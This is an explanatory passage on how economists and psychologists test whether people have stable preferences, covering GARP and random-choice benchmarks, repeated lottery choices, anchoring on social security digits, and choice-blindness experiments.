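With ten options, a random consumer would pass about once in ten million attempts. We learn almost nothing about a friend from perfectly consistent choices among three desserts, but perfect consistency among ten would be impressive.

Weighted John does better than the coin tosser. His generator picks flowers 60 percent of the time, sleep 30 percent and cats 10 percent, and draws again when it picks something that isn't on offer. He therefore chooses flowers over sleep two times in three, sleep over cats three times in four, and flowers over cats six times in seven. His choices form a cycle one time in seven, so he passes 86 percent of the time.

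### Two budgets that cross

Shopping can reveal more contradictions because a shopper rejects many baskets with each purchase. Someone who buys a basket reveals a preference for it over every basket that would have cost the same or less. The usual consistency condition is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. Suppose a shopper has revealed a preference for basket A over B, for B over C, and so on down to Z. GARP requires that A cost at least as much as Z when she bought Z. Otherwise, she could have spent less on a basket she supposedly liked at least as much.

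The mathematician and economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the shopper could have been maximising a utility function in which more is always better than less. The theorem doesn't show that the shopper was maximising anything.

Whether a random shopper fails GARP depends on the budgets. As Peck notes, two choices can never contradict each other if their budget lines don't cross. In his first simulation, each shopper had $100 at all three prices of x, so they could afford more when x was cheaper, and nobody gave up a bundle they could still afford when the price rose. All 14 random shoppers therefore pass GARP, including one who bought half as much x when its price halved. Her purchases still fit a utility function, though an odd one.

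To catch anyone, the lines have to cross. Suppose x costs $1 and y costs $2 on Monday, and the prices are the other way round on Tuesday. With $100 a day, the lines are

x + 2y = 100 and 2x + y = 100

The two budget lines meet where x and y are both 33⅓. A consumer who picks a random point on each line contradicts himself if he buys fewer than 33⅓ units of x on Monday, when x is cheap, and fewer than 33⅓ units of y on Tuesday, when y is cheap. Each of these has a probability of one third, and the two choices are independent, so he contradicts himself one time in nine. For instance, he may buy 20 of x and 40 of y on Monday, then 40 of x and 20 of y on Tuesday. On each day he spends $100, though he could have bought the other day's basket for $80.

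Different prices would not help much. If the two prices are $1 and $4, the probability that he contradicts himself falls to 4 percent. If they are $1 and $1.10, it rises to 23 percent, but the contradictions are tiny, because each time the basket he passed over was at most about 9 percent cheaper than the one he bought.

An experimenter can catch more random shoppers by waiting for the first choice before setting the second budget. In Peck's test, the price of x rises and the shopper gets just enough extra money to buy his old basket again. If he then buys more x, he contradicts himself, because he could have bought the new basket at the old prices and had money left over. When the price goes from $1 to $2, this test catches 39 percent of dart throwers who started with $100. In Peck's simulations of such tests, individual shoppers often failed and the averages of 10 shoppers also broke the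 rule, but the averages of 50 obeyed it.

### How bad is a contradiction?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and almost everyone fails it if they make enough choices. Economists therefore measure how serious the contradictions are, usually with *Afriat's efficiency index*. The index is the largest number e, up to 1, for which the contradictions disappear when we count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than e times the budget. A score of 1 means there were no contradictions worth measuring. The dart thrower who could have had each basket for $80 scores 0.8, so he behaved like somebody who wastes up to 20 percent of his money.

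A random shopper scores 0.98 on average with the Monday and Tuesday budgets, although that score sounds excellent. Eight times in nine he passes the test and scores 1. When he fails, his score lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.83. If the experimenter treats everyone above 0.9 as rational, the random shopper will qualify 93 percent of the time.

The index also misses some contradictions. In the test that gives the shopper just enough money for his old basket, even the smallest cut in the second budget makes that basket unaffordable and removes the contradiction, so everyone who fails the test still has an index of 1.

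### Becker's consumer changes sides

Stephen Bronars proposed a remedy in 1987, in a comment on earlier work that had tested GARP on purchase data: run the same test on random choices. An experimenter takes the budgets that people faced, simulates many shoppers who choose from them at random, and counts how many violate GARP. If few do, the test is too weak for passing it to mean much. This count, or the simulated shoppers' average efficiency index, is the *random benchmark*. According to a reader's comment under Langlois's post, Bronars cited Becker in his conclusion for the point that aggregate data are weak evidence of whether individuals satisfy GARP.

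This turned the random consumer, which Becker had used to defend rational choice theory from its critics, into the alternative that the theory had to outperform. Moscati and Tubaro's *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2009) examines experiments on consumer demand that compare the two. The as-if defence holds that people don't consciously maximise utility but behave as if they did. In *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011), Moscati and Tubaro survey six experiments that use Becker's consumer as the alternative hypothesis. They argue that the defence is weak in several ways and has had a bad influence on how economists design such experiments.

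Doing better than a random chooser is a low standard for a theory meant to describe people. If 60 percent of participants satisfy GARP and only 5 percent of random choosers do, the theory still fails to describe two participants in five. The comparison also doesn't test the theory against the many other ways people might choose, some of which are neither random nor rational.

The benchmark could also use a different kind of random shopper. The usual one is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line, so it sometimes spends nearly everything on one good. Suppose John's generator instead always spends between 25 and 75 percent of his money on each good. On the Monday and Tuesday budgets, it would fail the test only one time in 36. If it kept between 34 and 66 percent, it would never fail, though its choices would still be random within those limits. People who score better than the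 benchmark may therefore just have a habit of buying some of everything.

### How people score

For *GARP for Kids* (2001), William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry had seven-year-olds, eleven-year-olds and university students choose between bundles of snacks and drinks from 11 different budgets. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds made choices that satisfied GARP, compared with a little over 60 percent of the eleven-year-olds and about the same share of the students. Even the youngest contradicted themselves less often than random choosers would have. Consistency seems to improve a good deal between seven and eleven and then stop improving, at least for choices between snacks and drinks.

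Computer experiments can present many more budgets. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2007) asked 93 students to make 50 choices each. In each round, the student divided tokens between two accounts by picking a point on a line, and only one account, drawn at random, would pay out. The slope of the line, which set the relative price of tokens in the two accounts, changed from round to round. Most students had an efficiency index above 0.9, while simulated random choosers averaged about 0.6.

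Students at a good university may be unusually careful with this sort of puzzle. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi and different colleagues ran a 25-choice version with more than a thousand adults from a Dutch household panel. Their average index was about 0.88, against about 0.66 for random choosers. The Dutch adults' 0.88 is better evidence against randomness than the dart thrower's 0.98 from two budgets, because a random chooser has many more chances to contradict himself across 25 crossing budget lines.

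The same study found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the index had, on average, 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. This would be hard to explain if the scores were only luck, but it doesn't show that consistent people know what they want. They may be better at arithmetic or more patient with forms, and either would help both in the experiment and in managing a pension.

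None of these scores measures the share of a person's choices that are random. The index depends on the worst contradictions, so someone with an index of 0.88 may have made one large mistake and 24 perfect choices. Another person with the same index may have made a small mistake every time. A third may have changed his mind about risk halfway through and been consistent before and after. Failing GARP is therefore weak evidence that a person has no preferences. Passing it is also weak evidence of preferences when the test uses only two budgets.

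### Passing by rule

Still, a high score on 25 or 50 crossing budgets makes it very unlikely that the person was choosing like Becker's consumer, who is equally likely to pick any affordable basket. It doesn't show that the person had preferences, because a fixed rule can get a perfect score without them.

Someone who finds the experiment boring may put half of the budget into each account every time. These choices maximise √(xy), so they satisfy GARP on any set of budgets. Someone who always buys equal numbers of both goods also satisfies GARP, as does someone who spends everything on whichever good comes first alphabetically. By Afriat's theorem, this last shopper's choices fit a utility function in which only that good counts, though the shopper has never thought about either good.

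The John whose generator ran only once, in childhood, can also pass. Suppose it drew the number 37, and he has spent 37 percent of his money on x ever since. He will score 1 on every test of this kind for the rest of his life. An economist will report that his preferences are perfectly stable, although it is the randomly drawn number that has stayed the same.

Testing this consumer on more budgets won't expose him, because his rule fits a utility function at any prices. The observer has to change what the goods do for the consumer, as in the swap of the flower meadow and the cats. In the two-account experiment, the organisers could announce that the first account will now pay out nine times in ten. Someone who wants money and understands the announcement would usually move tokens into that account, while someone following a fixed share would not. A person who keeps equal numbers of tokens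 in both accounts is harder to interpret. He may be extremely cautious, since equal numbers guarantee the same payment whichever account is drawn, or he may just like the look of them.

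## Experiments that ask the same question again

The consumer who always spends 37 percent of his money on one good would make the same choice if offered the same budget twice, but Simple John probably wouldn't. Offering the same choice twice is a simpler test than GARP because it assumes nothing about what people like. Any fixed ranking without ties, however strange, should produce the same choice both times.

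### How often people change their answer

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed volunteers ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and many of them gave different answers to the same pair. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; journal version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva measured how often this happens among 80 students in Los Angeles. The students chose between lotteries that paid tokens, worth 20 to the dollar, according to the roll of a four-sided die. They saw ten pairs of lotteries three times each, with the repeats spaced far apart and unannounced. The computer picked one round to pay out.

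In three of the pairs, one lottery *dominated* the other, meaning it was better whatever the person thought about risk. The simplest was 103 tokens for certain against 98 for certain. Three other pairs were easy. In one, the students chose between 85 tokens for certain and a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96. The last four pairs were hard. In one, the choice was between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 with equal chances and one that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

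Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one pair. But when Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, they found that more than 78 percent of the time, a student gave the same answer to a pair all three times. Nearly all the changes came from the hard pairs. They also ran a new experiment with 103 students in Zurich, who saw each of 37 pairs four times. The table shows how many people did not give the same answer every time. Its second row covers a later part of the Los Angeles experiment, in which the students knew they were seeing each pair three times in a row.

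| Experiment | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Dominated pairs | Someone tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Ortoleva, three times, spaced | 39–51% | 0–3% | 0–6% | 75% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva, three times in a row | 33–48% | 1–6% | 0% | 75% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, four times, spaced | 50% | 1% | 4% | 88% |

The hard pairs alone would not distinguish these students from weighted John. If his generator picked the lottery on the left of the screen 80 percent of the time, and the lotteries stayed in place, he would change his answer to 48 percent of the pairs. But he would change his answers equally often on every kind of pair, including easy ones such as 103 tokens against 98.

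### Why it matters that the changes depend on the gap

Someone who follows the Boltzmann choice rule and chooses three times between two options of equal value has a 75 percent chance of changing their answer at least once. With β = 1, a gap of 1 in reward lowers that chance to 59 percent, and a gap of 3 lowers it to 14 percent. Simple John's chance stays at 75 percent whatever the gap, because his generator doesn't use any information about the options. So when people become more consistent as the gap grows, the value of the options must be affecting their choices.

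The observer needs to measure the gap without using the same answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked participants to make 20 further choices, estimated each person's attitude to risk from those, and used the estimate to calculate the gaps in the 37 repeated pairs. People answered more consistently on pairs with larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 across the pairs. An estimate from John's 20 choices would not have predicted any of his other answers. But the result is better evidence that people want money than that each of them has a particular taste for risk, because a lottery that pays much more on average will look better to almost anyone. At the level of one person and one pair, the estimated gap explained only about 5 percent of the variation in consistency.

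Agranov and Ortoleva had concluded otherwise. In their data, the gap had little predictive power once they accounted for whether a pair was hard or easy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that these labels already reflect the size of the gap. The two lotteries in a hard pair differed by at most 7.25 tokens on average, those in an easy pair differed by at least 15, and no pair fell in between. The reply seems right, and the Zurich experiment supports it. It included 30 new pairs, most with intermediate gaps, and people changed their answers to 16 percent of them.

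The labels also explain an apparent contradiction. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) repeated the experiment with 109 students in Rome and different lotteries, and found almost as much variation in easy pairs (34 percent) as in hard ones (38 percent). But one of the easy pairs offered a 37.5 percent chance of 10 or a 12.5 percent chance of 30, which are worth the same on average. People in a pilot study had answered it quickly and mostly alike, but that doesn't mean the two options differed much in value.

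Dominated pairs don't fit the rule. The choice between 103 and 98 tokens has a gap of 5, smaller than the 7.25 in the first hard pair, yet nobody changed their answer to it, while 39 percent changed their answer to the hard pair. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that options are easier to compare when they resemble each other feature by feature or when one comes close to dominating the other. That would explain why a difference of 25 cents produced perfect consistency. An observer who infers the size of a preference from how reliably people express it would wrongly conclude here that the students cared enormously about 25 cents.

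### Paying for a coin toss

The later part of the Los Angeles experiment is harder to explain as error. The experimenters told the students they would see each of seven pairs three times in a row, and 71 percent still changed their answer on at least one pair. They could hardly have forgotten their last answer, and tastes don't usually change within a few seconds. The students took a median of 7 seconds over a hard pair the first time and 2 seconds on the repeats, which is roughly the time it takes to move a mouse and click.

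Agranov and Ortoleva also asked students for their reasons, and two coders classified the replies. Among the students who had varied their answers and whose replies the coders classified the same way, 79 percent said they had varied them on purpose, mostly to hedge. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". Only one student said they were indifferent.

Standard theory does not allow for this. Because the computer paid only one round, choosing the 10-or-90 lottery twice and the safer one once gives the student a two-in-three chance of playing the first. If the first is the better lottery, every choice of the second makes the student worse off. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model in which people have several ways of valuing a lottery, don't know which to trust, and go by the one that gives the lowest value. Suppose one lottery is worth $10 by one standard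 and $4 by another, while a second lottery is worth $4 by the first standard and $10 by the other. A person who values lotteries this way treats each as worth only $4, but a coin toss between them is worth nearly $7 by both standards, so she has a good reason to want the coin toss.

When each pair of lotteries appeared for the fourth time in the first part of the experiment, the students could pay one token, or 5 cents, to have the computer choose between them by tossing a coin. Twenty-nine percent did so at least once, again mostly on hard pairs. Someone exactly indifferent between the lotteries would not pay to have one picked for him.

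Three short experiments showed that people also vary their answers when more is at stake, or when the choice is not about lotteries:

- With ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology gave different answers to one hard pair.
- Of 47 students choosing between $12 today with $10 in two weeks and $3 today with $22 in two weeks, 34 percent varied.
- Of 57 students choosing between $13 for each of three people and an unequal split of a larger sum, 42 percent varied.

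People seem to want some choices left to chance outside the laboratory too. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) cites a study of a German university admissions system that asked applicants for several rankings of universities at once and used only one of them. Fourteen percent of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, though they had nothing to gain by it.

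It is less clear that this desire explains the ordinary case, in which the same question comes back much later without warning. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this in Zurich by asking people, for each of the 37 pairs of lotteries, to pick one of five urns, which would select a given lottery with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. People picked one of the three mixed urns about a quarter of the time. If they had been deliberately randomizing in their earlier answers, someone who picked 75 percent for a lottery should have chosen it three times out of four. The urn they picked matched their earlier choices in only 15 percent of the cases in which they picked a mixed one.

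An exact match is a strict test, since the participants didn't know how many times each pair would appear. But if they had chosen at random each time, with the odds they later asked for, their choices would have matched those odds exactly about 40 percent of the time. Of those who asked for a 75 percent chance of the lottery that paid more on average, 71 percent had chosen that lottery all four times.

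People also rarely choose a coin toss when they have many chances to buy one. In another experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 221 people recruited online could take a coin toss in 28 of their choices. They took it 12 percent of the time when it was free, 6 percent when it cost 10 pence, and 4 percent when it cost 30 or 50 pence. If John pressed one of the three buttons at random, he would take the coin a third of the time at any price, so these people were responding to the cost. Some of their tosses were probably careless, because they took the coin in 5 percent of dominated pairs, where it could only hurt them, and in 7 percent of hard ones.

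Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* also finds that random variation in choice accounts for most of the mixtures people pick, and that a real taste for mixing accounts for only a few. So some people do want chance to decide, particularly when an experimenter draws their attention to the possibility, but most changed answers to unannounced repeats don't look like attempts to randomise. The difference matters to an observer, because a machine that observes someone choosing the 10-or-90 lottery two times in three will infer a mild preference for it and then choose it every time. If the person was hedging, she was trying to avoid getting the same lottery every time.

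### Caution that comes from the answer sheet

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat errors as preferences. Several studies had reported that people who score lower on tests of cognitive ability are more averse to risk. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) suspected that the question format was responsible. Such studies often give people a list of choices between a safe and a risky option and count how often they choose the safe one.

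Suppose a list has ten rows, and that a careful woman prefers the safe option in three of them. Her brother has the same tastes but answers one row in five wrongly. On average, he gets 0.6 of the three safe rows wrong and 1.4 of the seven risky ones, so he takes the safe option

3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.8 times

and looks more cautious than his sister. Now suppose a second list offers different amounts, so that people with their tastes prefer the safe option in seven rows. She takes it seven times and he takes it 6.2 times, which makes him look more daring. Simple John would average five on both lists.

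If people who score lower on the tests make more errors, they will seem cautious on the first kind of list and bold on the second. Andersson and colleagues gave both kinds to a large sample of Danish adults and produced correlations in both directions. In the working-paper version, they also fitted a model that allowed some people to make more errors than others, and found no significant relation between ability and risk aversion. They conclude that cognitive ability is related to random choice and not to a taste for risk.

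### The common ratio effect

A better-known finding may have a similar problem. Most people prefer $30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $40. But if we divide both probabilities by four, many prefer the 20 percent chance of $40 to the 25 percent chance of $30. Switching violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, because dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger. Economists call the switch the *common ratio effect*, and it has been a standard argument against the theory since Maurice Allais described it in the 1950s.

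Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap between the options by four, so errors of the same size will reverse more choices. Suppose everyone prefers the certain $30 and chooses it 80 percent of the time under the Boltzmann rule, which corresponds to a gap of ln 4 = 1.39. A quarter of that is 0.35, so in the second problem they choose the 25 percent chance of $30 only 59 percent of the time. Even though nobody's preference has changed, about 33 percent of people will then take the certain $30 in the first problem and the riskier option in the second, which looks like a systematic switch because only 12 percent will do the reverse.

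In this example, errors can make the riskier option the majority choice only if people differ. Suppose three people in ten always choose the $40 option in both problems, and the other seven choose the certain $30 nine times in ten. The share who choose the $30 option then falls from 63 percent in the first problem to 44 percent in the second.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, therefore asked 900 people for amounts instead of choices. In the example, they would ask what certain sum is as good as the 80 percent chance of $40, and then what sum at a 25 percent chance is as good as the 20 percent chance of $40. Someone whose true answer to both is $32 might say anything from $28 to $36 to the first question and from $16 to $48 to the second, where errors have a larger effect. As long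 as errors go up as often as down, both sets of answers will centre on $32. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio preference with this method.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that the valuation tests meant to replace biased choice tests are also biased, and have no predictive power if people follow standard expected utility theory. A follow-up by the original team, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2024), covers a wide range of amounts and probabilities and finds that people differ a good deal and that their answers change systematically with those numbers. The safest conclusion is that the familiar pattern of choices doesn't by itself show that people break the theory. Whether they do is still in dispute.

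### Seeing numbers imprecisely

The errors discussed so far happen after people have worked out what the options are worth, but errors may also happen earlier, when people take in the numbers. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose that the mind represents amounts of money imprecisely, much as it represents lengths or the number of dots on a screen. Adjusting an unreliable impression towards what is usual makes the estimate more accurate on average, but it affects large and small amounts differently.

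Suppose a woman is used to sums of about $10, and adjusts every impression a fifth of the way towards that on a logarithmic scale. Then $10 still seems like $10, but $20 seems like

10 × (20/10)^0.8 = $17.40

A person may turn down a fair coin toss for $20 and take $10 for certain because the toss seems to her to be worth only $8.70. The prize would have to be almost $24 for her to accept. An economist would call her risk averse, though she is trying to maximize her average winnings. Khaw and colleagues describe this kind of risk aversion as a perceptual bias that results from the best decision rule available to someone with imprecise impressions. They tested their model against the choice frequencies in a laboratory experiment.

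In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people how sure they were that their decision was the best one for them. The less sure people were, the less their decisions responded to the stated probabilities, so their answers moved towards the middle. Their summary of the same name for general readers gives the example of Barack Obama, whose intelligence officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at between 30 and 95 percent. Obama called it 50:50, which Enke and Graeber take to mean "I don't know".

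If someone moves every probability 30 percent of the way towards one half, a 10 percent chance seems like 22 percent and a 90 percent chance seems like 78 percent. A 10 percent chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, but seems worth $5.50 to this person. A 90 percent chance of $25 is worth $22.50 on average, but seems worth $19.50. The person looks fond of risk when the chance is small and afraid of it when the chance is large. People do behave like this, and *prospect theory*, the best-known alternative to expected utility theory, treats this pattern as part of how they weigh risks.

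John shows an extreme form of the same pattern. If his generator picks any price between $0 and $25 with equal probability, he will offer an average of $12.50 for each lottery. That is five times what the first is worth and little more than half what the second is worth.

### Caution about money that was never at risk

If imprecise thinking causes the pattern, it should also appear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with "deterministic mirrors" of lotteries. A lottery might give someone a 10 percent chance of $25. Its mirror gives them 10 percent of $25 for certain, or $2.50, but describes it in the same complicated way. People overvalued and undervalued the mirrors much as they did the lotteries, and those who showed the pattern strongly in one tended to show it in the other. Oprea concluded that much of what economists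 had taken for attitudes to risk is a response to complexity.

In a comment on Oprea's paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attribute the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and their answers were very noisy. They valued a clearly better option below a worse one 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues found that these participants accounted for the similarity. A post on Data Colada, a blog on research methods, adds that Oprea's paper doesn't explain how complexity would lead to the specific pattern prospect theory predicts.

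Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics made his result disappear only by both dropping everyone who had made an error and looking at the median. In the remaining quarter of the participants, he still finds the pattern in the mean. He considers the median a poor summary of these data.

A mean can show the pattern even if nearly everyone values the mirrors correctly. Suppose nine people in ten say that the $2.50 mirror is worth $2.50, and the tenth, like John, names a price at random between $0 and $25. The mean will be $3.50, because there is far more room for error above $2.50 than below it. For the mirror worth $22.50, the mean will be $21.50 for the opposite reason. The median would be close to the right answer in both cases, but it can also hide a large minority who misjudge the mirrors in the same way every time. Repeating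 the questions would help to distinguish random errors from consistent ones, since only the random errors would change from one time to the next.

The critics have the better case on the main claim. A participant who hasn't understood the mirrors may treat them as lotteries, in which case his answers for mirrors and lotteries will match whether or not his attitude to risk is real. And even if complexity can produce the pattern without risk, it doesn't follow that risk plays no part when it is present. Oprea's experiment still shows that the usual pattern is not enough to establish a preference about risk, because confused people produce it even when there is no risk.

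These experiments give good evidence that people prefer more money to less, since they almost never choose 98 tokens over 103 and become less reliable only when the options are close or hard to compare. The evidence that they have a stable attitude to risk is weaker, because the measured amount of caution depends on the list of questions, on whether people choose or name a price, and on how the economist models errors. Some of the caution is probably real, because the participants who understood Oprea's questions seem to have valued a lottery differently from the same sum without risk, but nobody has established how much. This matters when someone has to choose for the woman who turns down the coin toss for $20. Her choices would be the same whether she dislikes risk or only underestimates $20, but the person acting for her should turn it down in the first case and accept any prize above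 $20 in the second.

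## Experiments that change the answer without the person noticing

The people in repeated-choice experiments changed their answers on their own, but psychologists can also make answers change by altering something that doesn't affect what the options are worth. These results have persuaded many psychologists that people often have no answer ready when asked what they want, and work one out on the spot. A preference formed this way is called a *constructed preference*.

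The best-known example compares an 8-in-9 chance of winning $4 with a 1-in-9 chance of winning $40. *Preference Reversals* (Tversky and Thaler, 1990) describes a study in which 71 percent of people chose the first bet, but 67 percent put a higher price on the second. At least 38 percent must therefore have chosen the first and priced the second higher. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the prize when naming a price, because both are in dollars, and more attention to the chance of winning when choosing.

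A constructed answer differs from a random one because it has a cause. Simple John would also choose the first bet and price the second higher about a quarter of the time, but he would do the opposite just as often. With real people, an observer who knows whether the question asks for a choice or a price can predict which way most of them will lean, and a new group will probably lean the same way. People can also have values and still construct their answers. Someone who enjoys wine may have to work out what a bottle is worth to her because nobody has ever asked.

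### A price from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they named the most they would pay for each. They might actually have to buy one of the products, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The table shows the average answers for four of the products.

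| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low ones. But more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one, and both groups offered about 35 percent more for the rare wine.

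Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices, not a single figure. A student whose range for the average wine runs from $5 to $30 has no ready answer when asked whether she would pay $25. If she says yes, for whatever reason, she has to price the rare wine above $25 to be consistent.

People may have some idea what wine costs in a shop, so the next experiments used a shrill noise, which has no market price. Students heard it through headphones, then named the payment they would need to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who were first asked whether they would do it for 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The difference between the groups remained after nine rounds of practice, and also in an auction where everyone could see the other bids. Bids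 converged within each group, but on a level that depended on the amount in the first question.

The first number also mattered more than later ones. In another experiment, students heard three different noises, and the question before each one mentioned an amount of money. The amounts were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for some students, and 90, 50 and then 10 for others. For the last noise, the first group wanted 45 cents and the second wanted 63. This suggests that people were staying consistent with their first answer, since someone who treated each number as a hint would have no reason to favour the earliest.

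This experiment comes closer than any other to the version of John whose generator ran only once, in childhood. A meaningless number sets the level of a person's valuations, and her choices are orderly from then on. Economists' tests of consistency would not detect this because, as Ariely and colleagues point out, a shopper who remembers all her earlier choices and keeps the new ones in line with them will never choose in a cycle. But an economist estimating her gain from buying a bottle of the average wine for $15 would get about $13 if her number was high, and would conclude that she shouldn't buy it if her number was low. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same team, concludes that one person can value the same thing at $10 or $30 depending on such accidents.

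However, the digits did not affect which wine the students thought was better. They also seem to have changed the prices students put on the noise without changing how unpleasant they found it. At the end of one experiment, students ranked the noise among eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and the rank did not depend on their social security number.

The effect can occur without money, though. In the last experiment, people chose between hearing the noise and drinking a mix of vinegar and Gatorade. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose question mentioned three minutes. So an arbitrary number can affect how people trade one experience against another, but perhaps only when the number was part of that comparison from the start.

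### Later tests of the price effect

*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) reports a repeat of the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 19.6 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for 25.2. The difference was 29 percent, compared with 50 percent in the original, and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). Both studies counted any answer above 100 cents as 101. When Maniadis and colleagues used the answers as given, the difference disappeared.

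A surprising first result deserves caution. Suppose one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80 percent of true hypotheses and 5 percent of false ones. A positive result will then be right in only 64 percent of cases (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045)). A second, independent positive result raises this to about 97 percent.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the Bologna experiment was too imprecise to count as a failure to replicate. Almost half of its prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to pull them down. Uri repeats the social security experiment with his own students every year and reports that it works.

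They are right that the Bologna estimate is imprecise. It was 0.26 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.71, which allows for no effect or a fairly large one. It is still well below the original estimate of 0.94, which nobody can recheck because the data from the original noise experiment are no longer available. Journals have retracted two other papers that Ariely co-wrote, one on dishonesty and one on deadlines, after critics questioned the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Neither retraction concerns the work on prices, but they are a reason to rely more on other teams' findings.

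*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on judgements of many kinds and finds an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for unpublished failures. But it finds evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when the number is random or when people have a financial reason to answer carefully. Both conditions matter here, because a person who takes a number for a hint about the price may be sensible to adjust her answer. Chapman and Johnson (1999) found that about a third of their participants thought their social security digits were informative. When people roll dice to produce the number themselves, and so know it means nothing, their prices hardly change. Numbers can therefore probably shift the prices people give, but it is doubtful that an obviously meaningless number can triple them.

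### Swapped photographs

An experimenter can also change the answer after the person has given it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those rounds, it showed the face they had not chosen. To make the swap, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and slid the hidden copy across the table while keeping the visible one.

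Experimenters secretly swapped the face a person had chosen for one they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people failed to object to 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and that 70 percent were still undetected after the experiment. Johansson and colleagues called this failure *choice blindness*. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Others described the face they had chosen while looking at the other one. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion.

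Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the trick to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. People marked how far they agreed with statements on a clipboard. When they turned the page, a patch of glue pulled off a slip of paper and exposed two statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected.

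During the Swedish election campaign of 2010, Hall and colleagues altered people's answers to a political questionnaire so that their total score favoured the opposing coalition. The participants noticed at most 22 percent of the changes, and 92 percent accepted the altered score. Afterwards, 48 percent were willing to consider voting for the other coalition, while ordinary polls had found no more than 10 percent of voters open to switching. People who would consider switching minutes after an interview may not vote that way, but the difference from the polls is still large.

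These results suggest that people don't know their own opinions, and the psychologist Nick Chater concludes that the mind has no hidden depths. But the results depend on people speaking up when they notice a swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people do. They had 41 people choose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of the choices. People reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they looked through all the pairs and identified 84 percent of the swapped ones, including 83 percent of those they had not reported. They wrongly picked out fewer than one pair each. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped photographs, even when they didn't report the swap.

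Ten people had never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought it was part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the photograph in front of them. Many of those who reported only some of the swaps had assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

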